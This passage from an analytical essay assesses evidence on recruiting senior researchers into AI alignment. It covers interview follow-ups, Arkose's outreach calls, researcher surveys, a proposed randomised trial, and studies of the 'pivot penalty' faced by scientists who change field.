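People who accepted the argument about designers' intentions took action about twice as often as the others, while people who accepted the argument about shutdown took action about half as often. Someone who had asked about only one argument could have explained either result convincingly.

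The best predictor of whether people reported a lasting effect was whether they had said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something. The correlation was 0.49 among the 50 people with answers to both questions. But the same person gave both answers, and someone who tells an interviewer out of politeness that she has changed her mind may also be polite in an email five months later. Gates also tended not to ask this question of people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Of the 19 people who said they hadn't changed their minds and later replied to the email, seven still reported a lasting effect.

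The correlation between changing one's mind and a lasting effect is probably not a fluke. Its p-value was 0.04 percent, and a strict correction for the 66 possible pairs among the 12 answers and combinations of answers would require one below about 0.08 percent. Many of the other correlations could be flukes. The analysis also compared the same 12 measures with 31 facts about each person, such as rank, country and field, which makes 372 correlations. If none of these were real, about 19 would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, and 17 did when the analysis used people's own descriptions of their fields. The strongest of the 17 was that people at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a p-value of 0.2 percent. With 372 independent tests, there is about an even chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck.

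The study is only weak evidence that predisposition matters less than recruiters think. With 82 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to pass the 5 percent threshold, so the study would probably have missed a true correlation of 0.2. It also measured only awareness and sympathy, whereas contacts and skills seem to have mattered a great deal for Barak. And the outcome was a reaction to one conversation, which prior interest might affect little even if it strongly affects whether someone spends the next five years on alignment.

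### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers. On each call, Arkose's staff introduced AI safety, discussed research close to the professional's own and suggested next steps. They could then put the professional in touch with one of 38 expert advisers. Arkose spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 52 percent gave feedback immediately after their first call, and 78 percent of those respondents said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

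About 126 of the 311 callers said they felt accelerated, which is 78 percent of the 52 percent who gave feedback. The share among all callers is therefore between about 41 percent, if none of the 149 or so who gave no feedback felt accelerated, and about 89 percent, if all of them did. If they were half as likely as respondents to have felt accelerated, the share is 59 percent. People who enjoyed a call are probably more willing to fill in a form about it, so the true figure is likely to be below 78 percent, but it could still be more than half.

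These limits allow for the missing forms but not for mistakes in the completed ones. After 161 calls, Arkose described the question as being about how much people thought the call would change their involvement. An answer given minutes after a call is therefore mostly a forecast, and it may also reflect politeness towards someone who has just given free advice. People were about equally positive about calls with Gates (79 percent) and with Victoria Brook, who took over as director (76 percent). Gates and Brook may have been equally good at the calls, or the question may have failed to detect a difference.

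Arkose asked people how much sooner they had got involved because of the call, which most programmes don't ask. In a sample of 115 people who gave feedback, 42 said it had brought their involvement forward by one to three months, the most common answer. Three others said their trajectory had changed too much to put a number on it. If the 42 were right, they would have got involved without the call, at most about three months later.

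The calls could be a good use of money even if the gain was that small. Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000. If everyone who felt accelerated gained two months, each month gained would cost roughly $560 to $1,230, depending on how many of the people who gave no feedback also felt accelerated. Colbourn's proposed fellowships would cost more than $400,000 a month, but they would pay for full-time research, while "involvement" might mean reading papers in the evening. If involvement took up a tenth of someone's working time, the equivalent of a month of full-time work would cost ten times as much, or about $5,600 to $12,300. These estimates all assume that people did what they had forecast.

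Arkose also sent people a short form six months after their call. By the time of the 115-person sample, it had received only 12 replies. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Those three are the closest thing to successful recruits in Arkose's records, but we can't calculate a success rate from them. If Arkose had sent the form to 100 people, the share who had done new research could be anything from 3 to 91 percent, depending on what the 88 who didn't reply had done. Gates got a far better response with a few yes-or-no questions, sent to people who had already received a payment.

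When Arkose announced that it was closing, a commenter asked whether it had tracked callers' careers or publications. Arkose doesn't seem to have published any such record. The closest thing is a follow-up with 14 people who gave feedback on the experts Arkose had introduced them to. Nine told Arkose six weeks later that they had spoken to the expert. The sample is tiny, but these people were reporting something they had done.

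The callers were also more predisposed towards AI safety than Gates's interviewees. Only 179 of the 311 calls came from direct emails to authors at three leading conferences. The other callers were referred or applied through the website, and Arkose described them as already interested in AI safety. Arkose had also filtered its email list for the people most likely to benefit. The response rate fell from 2.9 to 1.7 percent as it worked down this list, which suggests that the ranking predicted interest. But at the same time, a new director moved the calls to British working hours, which suited Americans less well. Arkose's results would have been much more informative if it had published the feedback separately for people it had emailed and people who were already interested.

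Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Shortly before closing, it said several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their bar. It got little feedback on its applications, and guessed that funders might worry about clumsy outreach putting senior people off. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the calls failed. If the list of callers still exists, somebody could look up what all 311 have published since, including those who never filled in a form.

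### Researchers who changed their minds without a call

Even if someone looked up what the researchers did after their calls, they would still need something to compare it with. Comparing the same people before and after the call wouldn't isolate its effect, because many AI researchers, most famously Bengio, changed their views during these years without anyone trying to recruit them.

AI Impacts, the project that Grace ran on a small grant in 2015, has repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to outperform people at every task. Taken together, the researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the summer of 2022, and by 2047 in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but people from the new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain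 the change.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that about 15 percent of the people invited in 2023 answered, several times the rate that Gates or Arkose achieved. Those who answer may still differ from those who don't. If about 31 percent of researchers worry about AI, and they are one and a half times as likely to respond as the rest, a survey will find that 40 percent are worried. But if this bias stays about the same from one survey to the next, it can't produce a jump of 13 years.

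The share of researchers who thought society should give safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, and was 70 percent in 2023. Most of this shift came before ChatGPT, which changed researchers' predictions of when powerful AI would arrive but hardly affected their views on prioritizing safety research.

Researchers also seem to have become more familiar with alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. Among the academics, 70 percent knew at least a little about the alignment problem, whereas only 41 percent of Gates's interviewees had heard of alignment. The real change may be smaller, because about 10 percent of the people Field emailed responded, and they knew the survey was about AI safety, so it probably attracted people who were already interested. In the whole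 sample, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43 percent thought people generally overstate those risks.

Suppose an outreach group called 100 researchers in the summer of 2022, and the number doing some safety research rose from ten at the time to 25 by the end of 2023. If the number among 100 similar researchers who got no call rose from ten to 22, the calls account for only three of the 15 additional researchers. Even three might be an overestimate, because people who accept a call about AI may also be more willing to change direction when they see ChatGPT.

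Gates and Arkose partly avoided this problem by asking people how the conversation had affected them. But those people then had to separate its effect from other influences. Between Gates's interviews and the follow-up, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which helped to persuade Aaronson that worrying about AI was prudent. An interviewee who was thinking more about AI risk by July could easily have overestimated or underestimated the interview's effect.

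### A randomised trial of outreach

Choosing at random which researchers to call separates the effect of the call from the effect of news about AI progress, because those who are called and those who aren't see the same news.

Field's survey included a small experiment of this kind. It randomly assigned each person one of four texts about technology. Three were warnings of danger, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. People rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of the final ratings alone would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect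 from a short passage. The result is therefore compatible with a modest effect, and we can't tell from it whether a conversation would do more.

In a trial of calls, it would be much better for the funder to randomise established researchers after they have agreed to talk than to invite a random half of a list. If only 2 percent of those invited accept, as with Arkose's emails, 98 percent of the invited group never have a call, and the difference between the two halves would be far too small to detect.

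She would then need to offer the others something, since people who agree to a conversation and are then refused one may be annoyed, which could put them off the subject. Gates's interviews suggest sending everyone the same invitation to a paid conversation about their work and the future of AI. Half would hear the arguments about alignment, discuss research problems close to their own and get an introduction to someone in the field. The other half would have an equally long and friendly conversation without these things. Participants wouldn't know which version was being tested, so politeness should affect both groups about equally. The funder could explain the purpose at the end.

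The main outcome should not depend on anyone filling in a form. It could be whether a person has published substantial alignment research, defined in advance and judged blind, as in a follow-up of grant applicants. The funder should apply this test to everyone, including people who say they have lost interest, and should also record jobs, grants and students.

Measuring the outcome several times would show whether the calls only accelerated people. The next table gives invented results for two possible trials.

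| Share who have published alignment research | Alignment conversation | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| After two years, in both trials | 15% | 5% |
| After six years, if the calls mostly accelerated people | 21% | 20% |
| After six years, if the calls brought in new people | 21% | 10% |

The two trials look the same after two years. In the first, almost as many people in the other group have published by the sixth year, so the calls mainly led people to publish sooner. In the second, the gap remains, and the calls seem to have added researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. A funder who stopped tracking results after two years could not tell which of these effects the calls had.

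If a call brought researchers' involvement forward by one to three months, the effect would be hard to detect even in a good trial, because papers often take longer than that to appear. The funder could ask participants each month what they are working on, though some answers would be missing. She could also ask everyone who heard the alignment arguments to estimate how much sooner they got involved because of the call, as Arkose did, and compare the average estimate with the difference between the groups. If the two roughly agreed, the feedback Arkose collected would become much more credible.

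To detect the two-year difference in the table, the trial would need about 140 people in each group. In about 18 months, Arkose held more calls than that in total, though many of its callers were already interested and some were probably too junior to count as senior recruits. If the true difference were only between 5 and 10 percent, the trial would need more than 400 people in each group, and several organisations would have to run it together.

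## Studies of scientists who changed field

A trial with hundreds of senior researchers would take years, but publication databases already cover millions of scientists, many of whom changed field. These records can supply a base rate, which is how often people in a broad group succeed. They also allow some checks for selection effects that need a larger sample than a few dozen alignment recruits.

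The largest study of this kind is *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Nature, 2025), by Hill, Yin and colleagues. Its main results come from 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and 1.7 million American patents. The team found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less often the new work has a high impact, a decline they call the pivot penalty.

### Measuring how far a researcher has moved

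Hill and colleagues treat the journals a researcher cites as a sign of the knowledge she draws on. They compare the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in all her papers from the previous three years. In an invented example, a topologist writes her first alignment paper, and her old and new references come from only three journals.

| | Topology journal | Algebra journal | Machine learning journal |
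|---|---|---|---|
| References in her earlier papers | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| References in the new paper | 0 | 30 | 40 |

We multiply the two numbers in each column and add the results, which gives 1,800. We then find the length of each row, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and get 100 and 50. Dividing 1,800 by 100 × 50 gives 0.36, the cosine similarity of the two rows. The pivot size is 1 minus this, or 0.64. Pivot size ranges from 0, for a paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, to 1, for a paper that cites none of the earlier journals.

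A score of 0.64 is close to normal. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, put the median at 0.60 for papers from 2020 that were not about COVID-19. The data include about 40,000 journals, so researchers often cite new ones without changing subject. When Hill and colleagues sorted references into 154 fields instead, only 5 percent of papers had a pivot size above 0.5, but the penalty remained.

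The score depends on the knowledge a paper uses, not on the problem it addresses, so it can differ between two moves that many people would describe as the same change of career. A complexity theorist who starts writing about AI safety makes a small pivot if he mostly cites the cryptography he has always cited, and a large one if he drops his old tools and learns to run experiments on language models.

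### The fall in high-impact work

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5 percent most cited from its field and year. They sorted the papers by pivot size into 20 equal groups. Hits made up 7.4 percent of papers in the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2 percent in the group with the largest. For patents, the figures were 8.0 and 3.8 percent. On average, papers with the smallest pivots were in the 58th percentile for citations, and those with the largest were in the 36th.

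The most useful figure for a funder is Hill and colleagues' estimate that scientists who publish in a broad field new to them, out of 22 such fields, have about a 40 percent lower chance of a high-impact paper. They base this on how high-impact papers become less common as pivot size increases. The average pivot size is about 0.7 for papers in a new field, compared with 0.5 for other papers.

The 2.2 percent figure covers only published papers, so it leaves out some failures. Hill and colleagues also followed 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal or similar venue within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest did. If unpublished preprints can't become hits, the figure falls to about 1.5 percent.

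An eminent recruit can suffer a pivot penalty and still be among the best people available, so the penalty doesn't imply that she will do worse than the people already in alignment. If, say, 20 percent of her papers are hits in her own field and moving reduces this rate by 40 percent, 12 percent of her papers will still be hits, more than twice the rate for an average paper. This invented example assumes that her ability carries over and that the penalty is proportional, which nobody has shown for scientists of that standing.

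The penalty also describes a researcher's first years in a new field better than her later ones. The main measure covers only the previous three years of work, so a topologist who has spent three years working full time on alignment is no longer pivoting when she writes her next alignment paper. Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone whose pivot fails should give up or stay and build expertise. If expertise takes several years to build, a one-year fellowship of the kind Colbourn proposed would pay for the least productive part of the move.

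### Whether older researchers lose more

The penalty appeared at every career stage, but it is less clear whether it grows with age. In papers from 2010, the penalty was 1.6 percent steeper for each additional year of a researcher's career. Hill and colleagues call this yearly increase small, but over 20 years it adds up to a penalty about a third steeper.

Comparing each researcher's papers with her own other papers reverses the pattern. To make the career stages comparable, this analysis covers people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. Going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 5.0 percentage points for people in the first three years of their careers, 3.7 points for those with four to nine years, and 3.1 points for those with ten or more. These estimates are too imprecise to show that experienced researchers lose less, but they give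 no reason to think that experienced researchers lose more.

They also suggest a smaller typical loss for senior recruits. For the most experienced group, going from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the chance of a hit from roughly 6.4 percent to 5.8 percent, a loss of about a tenth instead of 40 percent. This estimate comes from fitting a straight line to a single year of papers, so a funder might reasonably plan for a loss between a tenth and 40 percent, and a larger one for people from very distant subjects.

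### Whether moving causes the fall

Scientists who change field may differ from those who stay. Some move because their research is going badly, and they might have written weak papers in any field. Comparing each researcher's papers with one another removes the effect of differences in talent that stay constant over a career. With this adjustment, the gap between the smallest and largest pivots falls from 5.2 points to 3.9, so differences between people explain perhaps a quarter of the original gap.

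But this can't account for something that changes over time, such as running out of ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore used retractions, which pushed researchers who had relied on the retracted papers to move. They identified 13,455 retracted papers and the scientists who had cited them before the retraction, leaving out the papers' own authors. They compared these scientists with others who had cited different papers from the same journal and year and had been publishing at a similar rate.

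After the retraction, the 18,505 scientists who had cited a retracted paper at least twice increased their average pivot size by 0.037 compared with the other group, and their chance of writing a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the move caused the whole fall, a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower that chance by about 19 points. Comparing researchers with themselves in the 2010 papers gives a fall of about 5 points, so being pushed into a move seems to lower the chance of a hit more than three times as much as moving in the ordinary course of a career.

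One explanation is that scientists usually move when they see an opportunity that suits them, and a retraction doesn't give them one. If so, recruits who join out of interest should do better than those who join for the money. This fits Aaronson's remark that he has a terrible record of working on topics because he felt he should.

The other explanation is that a retraction hurts scientists even if they never move, because readers may lose trust in the area and cite their remaining papers on it less. A smaller test, which followed 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited studies that failed to replicate in 2015, gives some reason to suspect this. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014, but their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 points. If pivoting caused the whole fall, a full pivot would at that rate lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise,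 so this may be noise, but the failed replications may also have reduced the psychologists' citations in some other way. The retraction study makes it more likely that moving itself lowers the chance of a hit, but the effect is probably smaller than 19 points.

### COVID-19 as a new field

COVID-19 is probably the closest parallel to alignment in these data, because it was a new and urgent subject that nobody had specialised in. By May 2020, 4.5 percent of new scientific papers were about it. Their median pivot size was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year.

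Hill and colleagues give three examples of authors who turned to COVID-19. The first had studied coronaviruses and related viruses in camels and bats, and had a pivot size of 0.18. The second had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza, and scored 0.51. The third had published on the statistics of urban crime, then wrote about the difficulty of forecasting the epidemic, and scored 0.95. The third author resembles a mathematician entering alignment, who has general methods that might apply but little knowledge of the subject.

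The papers were too new to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often their journals had published hits in the past. Papers on COVID-19 appeared in better journals on average, presumably because editors were eager for them. But papers with larger pivots did worse, and the 45 percent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared in worse journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with median or smaller pivots.

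Papers by larger teams and by teams with new co-authors did better, but within each kind of team, larger pivots still went with lower impact, with or without a grant. This suggests that neither funding nor a new collaborator removes the penalty, though the study didn't record whether the new co-authors were experts in the subject.

The penalty was less widespread for COVID-19 papers. When Hill and colleagues looked at each field separately, papers with larger pivots did worse in 89.5 percent of fields for other research in 2020, but in only 59.5 percent for COVID-19 papers. Some of those fields had as few as 20 papers, so part of the difference is chance. The size of a pivot may also matter less when a subject is new and even the nearest experts have a lot to learn.

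### Whether citations are fair to newcomers

Citation counts could show a pivot penalty even if the work were just as good. Readers in the new field may not know the newcomer, or may doubt her because she made her name elsewhere. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, and so for roughly the same readers. The penalty was about 26 percent smaller in this comparison, so reputation may explain around a quarter of it. Patents are also less likely to cite papers with large pivots, though inventors presumably care less than academics about who belongs to which field.

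The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, organised one evaluation of the 2024 version (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the method, but thought that the study had underexplored the benefits of pivoting (The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards and changing journal preferences might explain some of the result, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

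Hill and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but their results address some of this. The penalty was similar when they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so it isn't just that readers take a few years to notice a newcomer. It also remained when they measured distance by field. The point about benefits is harder to answer, because a move could set the researcher back and still help the field she joins. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, Nature's editors took this view and argued that science should encourage people to explore new fields.

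A low average would matter less if newcomers were responsible for the rare great successes, but citation data suggest that they are not. Papers with small pivots were between three and seven times as likely as papers with large ones to pass citation thresholds between the top 10 percent and the top 0.1 percent, and the disadvantage of large pivots grew as the threshold rose. The history of science has encouraging examples, such as the physicists who helped to found molecular biology, but these leave out the scientists who changed field and failed.

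Even the top 0.1 percent contains tens of thousands of papers, far more than have ever founded a field. If newcomers have an advantage only in founding fields, these data couldn't show it. A funder can still hope that a newcomer will found one, but she can't cite the study as evidence.

### Changing discipline at the start of a career

Established researchers who change field might suffer a penalty because they leave behind reputations and contacts built over decades. If so, people who change discipline before they have either should avoid the penalty. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of the applications, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the doctorate they had applied for.

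Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in their published abstracts. The average move was about as far as going from physics to astronomy. They compared applicants to the same programme in the same year and adjusted for grades, test scores, university, research experience and demographic details. An average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 percent, a relative fall of 5.3 percent. Having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale had about the same effect.

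The penalty seemed to shrink by roughly three quarters if at least one of the applicant's referees published in the field she was applying to. This evidence is only suggestive, because on the study's main measure of distance, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight. The difference was statistically significant on both alternative measures.

Even if the difference is real, it may not give a funder reason to pair recruits with people already in alignment, because applicants choose their referees. Someone who can get a letter from an astronomer has probably already worked with one, so, as with mentors, the letter may only be a sign that she was serious about astronomy before she applied.

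Students who enrolled after changing discipline took longer to finish. At any given time, the rate at which they graduated was 10.7 percent lower than for comparable students who had stayed in their subject. The two groups published about as much and were cited about as often. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable sign that the students who switched were more likely to be in the top 20 percent of their year for publications or citations, so the delay didn't seem to improve their chance of exceptional work.

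If admissions committees hold applicants from other disciplines to a higher standard, those who enrol should be unusually able in ways that grades don't show. Xiang and colleagues think the true penalties after enrolment are therefore probably larger than they appear. They also point out that a taste for novelty could lead someone both to change discipline and to leave a doctorate unfinished, in which case changing discipline didn't cause them to leave.

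### Fields medallists and the price of redirection

Colbourn wanted to approach Fields medallists. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what medallists do after winning in *Prizes and Productivity* (2015). They compared medallists with contenders, mathematicians of similar age and record who had won other major prizes but not the medal. Both groups had recently done outstanding work, so regression to the mean should have affected them about equally.

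The medallists and the contenders published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell compared with the contenders'. The medallists also became more likely to try unfamiliar subjects, which the medal seems to give them the freedom to do. Borjas and Doran attribute part of the fall in output to the time it takes to learn these subjects.

This is partly good news for a recruiter, because it means medallists are more willing than their near-equals to leave their subject. But they do so without any recruiter, so a medallist who takes up alignment after a generous offer might have been about to explore something new anyway. The recruiter would then have influenced where he went but not whether he moved. The recruiter should also expect few papers at first. Because the study counts publications, it can't tell us whether the exploring was worthwhile. A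 mathematician who spends two years learning a new subject and then solves an important problem in it may have used his time very well.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how much funding it takes to change the direction of scientists' research. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications on a specific topic instead of letting scientists choose their own. Myers looked at which scientists applied and how close the topics were to their previous work. He could then estimate how much money it takes to redirect scientists, because those who apply for a grant on a distant topic show that they consider the money worth the move. He found that even a small change of direction requires substantial funding. Xiang and colleagues cite his study for the finding that scientists tend to avoid large pivots even when big grants are available.

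Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted ones, which might more than make up for the extra cost. So his results imply that a funder should expect to pay extra to direct research, but not that she should give up on directing it.

These studies make it less likely that the small grants of 2015 changed what many professors worked on. An open call will mostly attract the researchers who need the least persuading, and they are the most likely to have entered the field without it.

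Some scientists may need less money to move into alignment than medical researchers need to change topic. Medical researchers who ignore a funding call can usually apply for money to continue their own work, and the topic offered to them may be no more important than the one they have. A scientist who has become convinced that AI could be catastrophic has another reason to move, as Bengio and Hinton did. But if that conviction is the main reason for the move, the money again explains less of it.

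### What transfers to alignment

Nobody seems to have measured a pivot penalty in alignment, and the field may be too small to measure one. Suppose 5 percent of alignment papers by established insiders are hits and 3 percent of those by senior newcomers are, which is the 40 percent drop that Hill and colleagues report for a change of field. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,500 papers from each group. The count of safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences was 2,328, and senior newcomers wrote only some of those.

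Moving from a distant field may be less of a handicap when the new field is young. The pivot penalty has grown over the past five decades in 88 percent of fields, which Hill and colleagues think fits with the growth of knowledge forcing each generation to specialise more narrowly. A newcomer to alignment in 2015 had relatively little to catch up on, though this advantage is presumably shrinking as the literature grows. But the COVID-19 papers show that a penalty can appear within months of a subject's emergence, because people who know the neighbouring subjects start ahead.

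The journal-based measure may work badly for machine learning, the main subject neighbouring alignment. The databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist can appear to pivot just by citing this year's papers. Hill and colleagues suspect that this is why three small areas of computer science are among the few fields where larger pivots went with higher impact. The larger areas of computer science show the usual penalty.

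Other studies give mixed evidence on whether staying close to one's subject helps established scientists. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* followed the same researchers over time and found that the impact of their papers rose by 25.7 percent when their specialisation increased by one standard deviation. The gain was smaller for more experienced researchers but never became a loss. Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than average in the first 12 years of their careers, but more often than average after that.

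Both findings can be true. Zeng and colleagues measured productivity by the number of papers, and a scientist with a large group can publish on many topics at once. Successful scientists are also freer to take risks, so their success may cause the switching rather than result from it. Moving between topics in physics is also a much smaller step than moving from topology to AI safety.

A funder who had to act on the evidence from other sciences would do best to look for problems that suit a recruit's existing tools. Bergemann and Morris are taking this approach, and Aaronson asked for it before he joined OpenAI. It lets them work on a new problem without making a very large "pivot", as Hill and colleagues use the term. The draft email suggesting that Terence Tao start with an introductory course on alignment was closer to a request for a full pivot.

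The argument for recruiting from distant fields is strongest if the people already in alignment are taking the wrong approach. An outsider's ignorance of the existing literature would then do her little harm, and she might see a better approach because she hadn't absorbed the assumptions behind the current one. Papers with large pivots do tend to combine knowledge in ways that are new to science, not just to their authors. But they usually lack the grounding in established combinations that most high-impact papers have. That grounding is clearly valuable in virology, but Marks and Ngo disagree about which lines of alignment research are making progress, so it is much less clear what a newcomer to alignment would need to learn, or who should judge whether her work was better for not having learned it.
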